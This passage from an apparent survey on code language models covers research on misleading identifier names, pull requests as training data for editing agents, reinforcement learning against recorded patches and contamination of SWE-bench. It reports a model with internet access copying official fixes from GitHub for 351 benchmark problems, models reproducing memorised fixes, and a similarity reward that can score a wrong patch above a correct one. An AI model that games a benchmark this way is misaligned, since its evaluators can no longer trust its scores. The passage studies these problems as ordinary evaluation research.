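They then compared the four kinds of renaming on only the more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each ClassEval program is worth 2.7 points, so small differences there mean little. Some of the larger differences don't fit the idea that models follow the meaning of names. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 80.2% to 75.5% with misleading names, but to 65.3% with neutral placeholders and 56.4% with look-alike strings. Look-alike strings are hard to tell apart even for a reader who ignores meaning, so part of the drop to 56.4%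 probably comes from confusing variables.

Function names seem to matter even in contest code, where variable names are short but a function may be called `makeSmallestPalindrome`. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that had to predict outputs without writing out their reasoning. Neutral renaming lowered their scores by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, but by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, a set of short synthetic programs in which every function is already named `f`. The two sets differ in other ways, so function names may not explain the whole difference.

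*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that was given a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model recognised the mathematical term and calculated the answer from the textbook formula instead of tracing the program's loops. This works as long as the method is correct, but a programmer looking for a bug in it needs to know what the code actually does.

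The results for newer models differ widely. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced all the names in CRUXEval with random ones from popular Python projects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro dropped only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

But names are probably not the main reason GPT-5.2's score fell. It also dropped to 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and changed the inputs. When they kept both and only reworded the instructions, asking the model to track types and errors, it scored 76.2%. Its near-perfect result depended on the exact form of the benchmark, perhaps because the model had memorised some of the answers.

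### Wrong names

A model loses evidence when names are missing and gets false evidence when they are wrong. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared these effects by replacing a function's names with either neutral placeholders or names from an unrelated function. They then showed a model descriptions of both functions and asked which fitted the code. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
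|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo did practically as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so the structure gave them enough information to choose correctly. They made many more mistakes with the donor's names. Llama 3 was right on 98.6% of the functions with neutral names and 73.3% with the donor's, so it must have been able to identify at least 25% of the functions from structure and still got them wrong when the names were misleading. The same subtraction gives 20% and 23% for the other two models.

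Wrong names can also change the code a model writes. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to finish a function that calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with neutral ones. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 Turbo counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, even though the line above calculated a mean. Across the completion tasks, donor names lowered the share of correct programs by 17% to 34% compared with the original names.

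Shen and colleagues replaced names one at a time and measured how many words the model's summary shared with a human description. The average score was 16.8 after they replaced a function name, 18.5 after a parameter name and 19.0 after a local variable. Function names had the largest effect even though they appeared only 1.1 times per function on average, compared with 3.3 times for parameters. This ranking applies to summaries, and the score may exaggerate the importance of function names because they often contain the words a person would use to describe the function.

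The effect nearly disappeared in an easier task. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type was clear from nearby code, for instance because the program had just assigned a list to the variable. Renaming the variables changed three models' accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points. Misleading names therefore seem to do most harm when a model has to combine evidence from many lines.

Shen and colleagues studied models that are old by 2026 standards. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) is a case study of a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main test program was a simulation in which points on a screen push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`, scrambled the code with a tool that makes programs hard to read, and asked the model to restore it.

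The restored code contained both wrong names, `attraction` and `amplification`, in all 12 runs. The instructions ranged from a plain request to a warning that someone might have planted false names, with an order to check each one against the algorithm. The model had evidently identified what the code did, because in 15 of 17 runs it wrote a correct description next to a wrong name, such as a comment about the strength of repulsion beside the variable `attraction`. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, `attraction` remained in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none. The model also corrected wrong names when the code had not been scrambled.

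The model kept even implausible names, such as `combustion` in place of `repulsion`. It may have treated the task as translation and the names as part of the original text. That is defensible, because someone who asks for restored code may want the names that were really in it, but it is harder to defend when the model was explicitly told to check them. The study covers two programs with three to six runs per condition, and Guzmán Lorenzo was the only judge of the comments and knew which names were false. The study is good evidence that this failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

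### Legitimate evidence or a shortcut

Human programmers rely on names as well. According to *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), an earlier field study found that experienced developers preferred names to comments for understanding code. Names help them form a hypothesis about what the code does, which they can then check. Names can mislead them too. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which some programmers' original variable names were worse for readers than `a`, `b` and `c`.

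The less reliably a reader can trace code, the more it should trust names. Suppose that 98% of names are accurate and that a reader who traces a function gets its behaviour right 90% of the time. If the name and the tracing disagree, and exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the name by $0.98 \times 0.10$ to $0.02 \times 0.90$, or about 5 to 1. If the reader's tracing is right 99.9% of the time, the odds favour the tracing by about 20 to 1. It is therefore reasonable for a weak reader to follow names in ordinary code, even though it will do badly on a test with false names.

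The same calculation suggests how to tell legitimate use of evidence from a shortcut. If the weak reader is warned that half of the names are false, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the code. A model that weighs names as evidence should respond to the warning in the same way. The decisive test would use programs that the model handles correctly with neutral names, and present them again with false names and a clear warning. The model's answers should stay correct. If they move towards the meaning of the false names, the names have replaced reasoning that the model could have done.

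Existing experiments come close to this test. Shen and colleagues told models that the names might be altered and had them substitute neutral ones before summarising the code. This recovered part of the loss, but the best summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 still scored below those for code with neutral names. A reader who ignored the false names should match the neutral-name score. Together with the results on choosing between descriptions, this gap supports the shortcut reading for those older models.

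Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, usually wrote correct comments, so it was still reasoning about the code's behaviour despite the false names. But it failed to apply that reasoning to the names it wrote. Gemini 3 Pro's stable score is evidence against a general reliance on names, although Spiess and colleagues chose names at random rather than to suggest a particular wrong answer.

A direct comparison with people gives mixed evidence. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of short programs. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same programs to seven small models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most of these models did too badly on the original code to show a clear effect, but two did well enough to compare:

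| | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models lost 10 to 12 points with misleading names but almost nothing with neutral ones, while the students lost about 2 points either way. The students took 140 seconds on average for the original code and about a minute longer for altered versions, which suggests that they switched to careful tracing.

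The improvement among experienced students may be due to chance, because only 15 students had at least a year of experience with Python and 11 with JavaScript. The original programs also had neutral function names, so the study can't show how much people gain from a good name.

Models do have information about behaviour that doesn't depend on names. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise a variable's role, such as keeping the best value found so far or adding up a total, from the internal activations of five open models. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, replacing names with neutral ones lowered the classifiers' scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 88. This shows that the information is available, but not that models use it when writing code. When Vasson and colleagues altered the activations associated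 with a role, the generated code often changed its use of variables but stopped working correctly.

Training can make a model rely more on code structure and less on names. Shen and colleagues trained the small model CodeT5 to summarise functions with neutral names. Its score on code with misleading names rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score on ordinary code fell from 22.6 to 20.9, because names there are usually right and the model had learned to use them less.

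## What commits and pull requests teach that finished files do not

A function's name indicates what the function is for, but a finished file doesn't show how its code developed. Coding agents mostly work on existing code, and a model trained only on finished files has seen the results of such work but not the steps that produced them.

### What a change record adds

Mira's commit pairs the old and new lines with a stated purpose, "No negative fines", and the linked issue adds the librarian's description of the problem. Predicting her edit from this record has two parts:

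$$p(\text{edit} \mid \text{purpose, old code}) = p(\text{place} \mid \text{purpose, old code}) \times p(\text{new text} \mid \text{place, purpose, old code})$$

The first factor is where to edit, and the second is what to write there. Training on finished files gives a model practice at something like the second, since it constantly predicts code from its surroundings, but no practice at the first. Finished files also can't teach a model how much to leave alone, which matters because Mira's correct change touches only one line of the program.

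A change record also contains the flawed code. In Nvidia's mid-training recipe, Singhal and colleagues apply the loss to the changes and, for some edits, to the old versions of the files, so the model is also trained to write the bug. The correction that follows labels the old line as faulty, much like the quality labels that Chen and colleagues suggested. But a model predicts text in order, so a label that comes after the line can't affect how the model writes it.

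### Two ways to write the same change

A full diff also records where the change belongs. If `fine` starts on line 41 of its file, Mira's diff looks like this with two lines of context:

```diff
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@
 def fine(days_late: int, rate: int = 10) -> int:
     """Return the fine, in cents, for a book returned days_late days late."""
-    return days_late * rate
+    return max(days_late, 0) * rate
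```

The header means that three lines starting at line 41 of the old file become three lines starting at line 41 of the new one. A model that writes a diff has to produce these numbers before it writes the lines they count. The file it reads usually has no line numbers, so it must also count lines to find line 41. The starting number is unrelated to the repair, so if someone adds two lines at the top of the file, the same fix starts at line 43. Git can often find the right place when the starting line is slightly wrong, but it rejects a diff whose line counts don't match its contents.

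A search-and-replace block identifies the place by quoting it:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return days_late * rate
=======
    return max(days_late, 0) * rate
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

An editing program finds the first text in the file and replaces it with the second. The block still works if the function moves, but the quoted text must occur exactly once. If `shelf` had another function that ended with the same line, the block would also have to quote the docstring above that line.

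### Commits and pull requests as training data

In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) treated commit messages as instructions and the code changes as responses. They collected CommitPack, almost 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages, and left out every commit that changed more than one file so that the messages would be specific. For instruction tuning, they cut this to 2 gigabytes. A message had to begin with a capitalised command such as "Verify", contain several words and refer to nothing outside the commit. Mira's "No negative fines" is clear, but it would fail this filter because it doesn't begin with a command.

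They then tuned StarCoder, an open code model, on 5,000 of these commits together with general chat dialogues. To test repair, they inserted a bug by hand into each of the 164 HumanEval solutions and gave the model the faulty function with its unit tests. The original StarCoder repaired 8.7% of the Python functions on the first attempt, the tuned model 30.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 47.0%. The tested models commonly failed by returning the buggy function unchanged.

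Muennighoff and colleagues also tried other instruction data in place of the commits, about a fifth of which were bug fixes. All the datasets helped about equally with writing new functions, but the models trained without commits were much worse at fixing bugs. This is good evidence that the commits taught editing, not just how to follow instructions.

For StarCoder 2, Lozhkov and colleagues collected about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. These supplied 19.5 billion tokens, about 2% of their largest training set, and issues supplied another 11.1 billion. Each document presents a pull request in chronological order, so review comments come before the revisions that followed them. In Mira's case, the maintainer's request for a test would come before the commit that adds it. The models initially trained on only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so the documents had to be compact.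 They show a changed file in full only a fifth of the time, and otherwise show just the region around the change. When a model sees only that region, it can learn little about where to edit.

*Seed-Coder* (2025), a report from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a task that includes this choice. ByteDance collected 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories that each had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. After cleaning, the commits came to about 100 billion tokens. The model receives the commit message, the project's README file, its directory tree and five files that a keyword search ranks as relevant. It must predict the paths of the files that changed, and then the changes themselves. For Mira's commit, it would have to work out from "No negative fines" which file calculates fines. The task's value depends on the message, since one that just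 says "fix" gives the model too little information to predict the change reliably.

### Cleaning 16 million pull requests

Neither the StarCoder 2 nor the Seed-Coder corpus shows by itself how much the preparation of change records matters. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, tested this by training the same model on two versions of such data. They began with 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and kept 3.05 million, or 18.6%. They call the result Clean-PR. These were the reasons for dropping the rest:

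| Problem | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable change to source code | 6.2 million | 38.1% |
| Probably the work of a bot | 4.1 million | 25.1% |
| Not merged or approved | 4.0 million | 24.5% |
| Old file or diff missing | 2.2 million | 13.7% |
| Change failed the validity check | 0.7 million | 4.1% |

Many pull requests had more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than the total removed. The first row includes changes that touch only documentation or settings.

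The validity check converts each diff into search-and-replace blocks and confirms that nothing was lost:

1. Apply the original diff to the old file with Git, which gives the correct new file.
2. Find each changed region and quote just enough of the old text around it for the quotation to occur once in the file.
3. Apply the finished blocks to the old file by plain text replacement, and keep the pull request only if the result matches the correct new file exactly.

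Zhu and colleagues also followed references such as "Fixes #12" and added the text of the issue, because programmers often cite an issue without repeating its contents. For training, they kept pull requests that changed at most five source files, and took no more than 2,000 from any repository. That left 2.0 million pull requests with 17.7 billion tokens. They then removed pull requests from repositories used in SWE-bench.

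For comparison, they prepared 17.4 billion tokens from the same raw collection in the style of StarCoder 2, with ordinary diffs. They mid-trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on each version. Both copies, and a third without mid-training, then received the same instruction tuning in finding files, finding the relevant regions and writing patches. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

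| Mid-training | Right files found | Right lines found | Patch could be applied | Issue solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 46.6% | 81.8% | 17.6% |
| Raw diffs | 77.7% | 48.4% | 82.4% | 20.4% |
| Cleaned data | 80.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% | 30.6% |

Mid-training on raw diffs added 2.8 points, and mid-training on the cleaned data added 13. Part of the advantage may come from practice with the test's format, since the instruction tuning and the test both used search-and-replace blocks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because among patches that could be applied, the share that solved the issue was 22% without mid-training, 25% after raw diffs and 32% after the cleaned data. The cleaned data also raised the score from 19.5% to 24.7% when Zhu and colleagues ran the model in OpenHands, an agent system with different editing commands, though they didn't test the raw-diff model there.

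The two training sets differ in format, filtering and the use of issues, so the 10-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of line numbers alone. Zhu and colleagues separated two of these factors in a smaller experiment with only the Python pull requests:

| Edit format | Description of the problem | Verified | Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace | Pull request and linked issue | 27.8% | 22.3% |
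| Diff | Pull request and linked issue | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| Search and replace | Pull request only | 25.7% | 20.4% |

The format added 3.4 points on Verified, and the linked issues added 2.1. The 2.1 points amount to only about ten of Verified's 500 issues, but both differences were in the same direction on Lite. If the effects add up, they account for a little over half of the gap. Stricter filtering may account for much of the rest.

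Mid-training on raw diffs also made the model worse at writing ordinary functions. Its HumanEval score fell from 54.1% to 47.6%, or about 11 fewer problems solved, while mid-training on the cleaned data raised it from 54.1% to 59.8%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that fragile line numbers and unverified context interfere with the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but the raw data also contained more settings files and other files that aren't source code, and they didn't repeat the HumanEval test with only the training data's format changed.

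All of these are research models, far weaker than the best models of 2026. The larger of Nvidia's two open models, with 120 billion parameters, solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified after mid-training and instruction tuning, but it solved only 15.7% of DeepSWE, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Zhu and colleagues compared kinds of data in a model of modest ability, and the differences could be smaller in a model that already edits well.

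### Human patches as a target for reinforcement learning

Mid-training teaches a model to predict a recorded patch token by token. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used recorded patches differently. Their model first reasoned about an issue, then wrote an edit, and received a score for the edit alone:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the edit has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{model's patch},\ \text{recorded patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

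A text-comparison function in Python's standard library calculates the similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both texts, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The model made 16 attempts at each issue, and training made the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the group's average.

This reward needs no working copy of the project and no tests, which is a great advantage when the data comes from millions of repositories with different requirements. But similar text can behave very differently. Here are three possible replacements for the faulty line in `fine`, compared with the line that Mira wrote:

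| New line | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return max(days_late, 0) * rate` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `return 0 if days_late < 0 else days_late * rate` | Yes | 0.64 |
| `return min(days_late, 0) * rate` | No | 0.94 |

The third line scores far higher than the second, which works, even though it charges late readers nothing and still gives punctual ones negative fines. The real reward compares whole patches, whose shared text would bring the scores closer together without changing their order. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from exploring other valid solutions. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but this worked less well because the model almost never reproduced a human patch exactly.

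After further training, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. This took a lot of computation, because the model wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests it had generated itself to choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

A simpler test shows more clearly what the training changed. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed editing and asked for a single patch:

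| Model | Correct format | Issue solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.3 | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% probably comes from learning the format. When the original model got the format right, it solved the issue 44% of the time, compared with 36% after reinforcement learning, although it may have managed the format mainly on easy issues. The supervised model is a fairer comparison because its tuning data included examples built from the same pull requests. Reinforcement learning beat it by 5.2 points.

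Reinforcement learning on issues also improved some skills it did not directly train. The share of correct predictions of a program's output on CRUXEval rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, and the score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, rose from 76.2% to 79.9%. Scores for using software libraries stayed the same. A mathematics score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but most of that gain came from presenting answers in the required form. Under more lenient marking, the score rose only from 70.9% to 73.7%. The supervised model did nearly as well on CRUXEval, at 75.1%, but fell to 73.2% on HumanEval+. The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised tuning is therefore that the model didn't lose other abilities.

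### Records of agents at work

By 2026, developers were adding records of the editing process itself to mid-training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) explains why a commit history is not enough. The history shows which files a programmer changed, but not how the programmer found them, chose what to read first or revised the code after tests failed, all of which an agent has to do step by step.

daVinci-Dev rearranged pull requests into the order in which an agent would work, starting with the issue, then the relevant files and finally the edits. This produced 68.6 billion tokens. Many commit messages contain little more than "fix" or "update", so a language model rewrote them as fuller explanations. These read like a programmer's reasoning, but the model had already been given the solution when it wrote them. The files labelled as relevant are those the programmer changed, so the data omits any searches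 that led to the wrong file.

For the second, the team ran an agent on real issues in working copies of projects and recorded each command with its result. These 3.1 billion tokens do include the agent's mistakes. About three quarters of the runs ended with failing tests, and the team kept them because they show how an agent responds to errors.

Experiments by different groups suggest that ordinary change records help most when a model's later training is weak. This table compares scores on SWE-bench Verified with and without them, before anyone adds recordings of agents to the mid-training:

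| Model and later tuning | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Clean-PR tuning | 17.6% | 30.6% | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, small set of agent runs | 34.8% | 39.5% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, small set of agent runs | 38.0% | 46.4% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, larger set of agent runs | 53.0% | 54.1% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, larger set of agent runs | 56.6% | 58.2% | 1.6 |
| Nvidia's smaller model, full tuning | 59.7% | 60.5% | 0.8 |

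The middle four rows come from daVinci-Dev. The last comes from an early experiment by Singhal and colleagues, whose data also included whole repositories and build logs. The models and data differ, so the table shows only a tendency. One likely reason is that good demonstrations of agents at work already teach a model much of what it could learn from pull requests.

Adding recordings of agent runs to mid-training raised the score of Nvidia's model from 60.5% to 63.5%. In daVinci-Dev, similar recordings raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 54.1% to 56.1%, but the larger model's only from 58.2% to 58.5%. Change records still add something that these recordings lack. Without later tuning, the larger daVinci-Dev model solved 47.1% of the issues after mid-training on agent runs alone, and 54.8% when Python pull requests were included. Pull requests cover far more projects and kinds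 of change than existing agent runs do.

Singhal and colleagues also found that change records can teach a narrow skill well. They tested whether models could read a file's complete history and write out its final state. A model with no diffs in its mid-training mix reproduced 1.3% of the files exactly, while one whose mix was half diffs reproduced 29.8%. But scores on this test did not reliably predict how well a model would later solve issues, which takes more than keeping track of edits.

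Recorded agent runs include many steps that a model shouldn't copy. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a model learns to imitate every step kept in the record, so a correct final patch is not enough. Its method therefore uses the human patch to help judge the steps that led to a solution. Human programmers leave no comparable record of their steps, but public records of agents' work are becoming available. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) collected the step-by-step records behind 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote in 1,602 repositories.

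### What histories leave out

Suppose that Mira first made `fine` stop with an error whenever `days_late` was negative. The returns page then crashed each time someone brought a book back early, so she deleted that version before committing anything. The history shows only the one-line fix, so a model trained on it has no example of the tempting solution that failed, or of someone noticing a mistake and changing course. Data cleaning removes more failures, since nearly a quarter of the pull requests that Zhu and colleagues collected had not been merged or approved. Some of those probably contained a maintainer's explanation of what was wrong.

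The reasons behind a successful change are often missing as well. "No negative fines" doesn't explain why Mira chose to treat an early return as zero days late. A linked issue describes the problem but not why the developer chose one solution over another, and the link can be misleading. Singhal and colleagues used a language model to compare issues with patches, and their list of possible mismatches includes pull requests that cite the wrong issue, mention one only in passing, fix part of the problem or do much more than the issue requires.

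Security fixes can lose their most important information in this way. Suppose Mira later adds the missing check on file names to `save_upload` and calls the commit "Tidy upload paths". She might choose that message to avoid alerting attackers before other libraries have installed the new version. The record then contains the vulnerable code and the safe code, but nothing to indicate that the difference matters. A model could learn this edit from it, but the message doesn't explain why other functions that handle file names from strangers need the same check.

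Filters can also remove fixes whose purpose is easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues dropped pull requests with words such as "bump" or "dependency" in the title. These pull requests typically replace one version of an outside library with another, often because the old version has a known vulnerability. They also dropped those whose descriptions mention Qwiet, a security scanner, as Lozhkov and colleagues had done. These filters sensibly remove automated and repetitive changes, but they also remove examples of routine security maintenance. None of these training studies measured how many unlabelled security fixes remained in the data.

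A merge shows only that someone with permission accepted a change. That person may have reviewed it carefully, glanced at it or written it themselves. Some merged changes turn out badly enough that a later pull request reverses them, and Singhal and colleagues had to include such reversals among their mismatches. Requiring a minimum number of stars, as they and ByteDance did, selects for popular projects, where more people may notice a mistake, but it is weak evidence of the quality of any single change. The faulty version of `fine` also entered `shelf` through a commit. If it had arrived in a merged pull request with a clear description, these filters would not have identified it as a bad example.

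## Telling learned skill from remembered repositories

SWE-bench takes its problems from merged pull requests in the same public projects that developers use to train code models. Zhu and colleagues removed the benchmark's repositories from the pull requests they trained on, but the model they started with may already have seen them in pre-training. Outsiders can't check the training data of the leading commercial models. A model that fixes a SWE-bench issue may therefore have worked out the fix or remembered it.

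### Memorisation, contamination and generalisation

*Memorisation* means that a model can reproduce specific content from a project, such as a function, a file path or a past fix. *Contamination* means that the training data contained material from the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any exposure to evaluation material before testing. *Generalisation* is the ability to solve problems whose solutions the model has never seen.

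Suppose a benchmark includes the librarian's complaint about negative fines. If a model's training data contained Mira's pull request, the test is contaminated for that model, even if it retained nothing from the pull request. A model that remembers `shelf` could also have an advantage on an issue written yesterday, because it has already learned which file calculates the fines. A model trained without `shelf` might still repair the function, having learned from other programs that a fine shouldn't be negative.

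### Naming the faulty file without seeing the project

Suppose that a model receives only the project's name and the text of the issue, and answers that the bug is in `shelf/fines.py`. It has seen neither the code nor a list of files. It may remember this issue and its fix, or it may know the project's files without remembering the issue. It may also have guessed, since programmers often put such a calculation in a file called `fines.py`. One correct answer can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different results on other issues:

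| Source of the answer | Old benchmark issues | New issues, same projects | Unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the issue and its fix | High | Low | Low |
| Memory of the project's files | High | High | Low |
| General knowledge of how programmers name files | Similar | Similar | Similar |

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, ran this test on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model named one file, and the answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the human fix had changed. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten, and the averages worked out from all ten models' scores:

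| Issues | Number | o3 | Average | Average without path hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 200 | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement, which can reveal the answer. The paper's summary gives the highest score on outside projects as 53%, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

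Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular benchmark issues and are also biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. The evidence that models memorised issues is good. On average, they scored 17 points higher on Verified than on newer issues from the same projects, and the gap grew to almost 20 points without the path hints. If models were also biased towards the benchmark's projects, they should do better on new issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, but the averages are practically the same. The outside projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, and models may have learned those files equally well. The test therefore can't separate memory of a project from general knowledge of how programmers organise code.

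The 17 points reflect more than memory of issues. Reviewers selected the Verified problems partly for their clear descriptions, which may explain why models score slightly higher on them than on other SWE-bench issues. Developers also move and add files over time, so a model with an outdated memory of a project would do worse on its newer issues.

Liang and colleagues also looked for memorised text. They gave models the code just before each passage that a fix had changed, but not the issue. In 31.6% of the Verified problems, Claude 4 Opus wrote at least one changed passage exactly as in the human fix, compared with 11.7% for o3-mini. Some of those passages may be short and easy to guess. Another test, in which models had to rewrite functions removed from a file, offers a better comparison because it also covers newer issues. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's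 functions matched the fixed originals, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a wider gap when they required models to name every file that a fix changed. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did this for 65% and 63% of the Verified issues, but for only 12% of issues from five other popular Python projects. This strict count is harder on projects with larger fixes. When one correct file was enough, the models scored 73% and 71% on Verified, and 43% and 45% on the other projects.

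Given a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 84% of the Verified issues and 87% of 109 issues from a January 2025 collection. A model that can read the paths has less need to remember them. Informative paths matter, however. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that disguising the paths lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's score at choosing the faulty file from 62.3% to 42.0%.

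### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. For example, one issue is a request for a tool to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the issue. The 59.4% applies only to the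 audited problems, which were chosen for their difficulty. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark (82 problems), and OpenAI did not audit the 362 remaining problems.

Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. When the tests check for something the issue doesn't mention, a model will find it almost impossible to pass from the issue alone, but easy if it remembers the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1.

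OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote details of the description and the exact new code. Guessing can't plausibly explain such answers, so these problems must have been in the training data. But OpenAI published selected examples without saying what share of the benchmark each model could recall. GPT-5 also had the official fix while asking questions and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

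OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's problems. On the 642 that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. During the repairs, they found that a model with internet access had copied official fixes from GitHub for 351 problems. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those. The new version therefore cuts off internet access during the test, but the near-perfect scores could still include some fixes remembered from training.

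### How much memory adds to a score

One way to estimate how much memory contributes to a model's score is to disguise a familiar project. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and code, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with GPT-5.4-mini falling from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming lowered scores the most. Rewording the issue alone made no difference to two of the three models tested that way.

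Names are also legitimate evidence of what code does, as the renaming experiments showed, so part of the loss could have nothing to do with memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but chance could have hidden a loss. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its score on Verified, and the same relative loss here would be only four or five issues.

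An agent working on one Django problem in the original project quickly searched for the right method and found the faulty file. In a disguised version of the project, it explored directories, read tests and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch, but took 217 actions instead of 37. Familiarity with Django had saved the agent a lot of searching, but it didn't need that familiarity to solve the problem.

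Another approach is to remove the problems that a model has probably seen. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, did this in two steps:

1. Give the model pieces of a project's code that stop just before an unusual word. If it supplies the missing words more often than guessing would allow, the project was probably in its training data.
2. Check whether the official fix was still present in the project's last version before the model's training cutoff. If so, treat the problem as contaminated.

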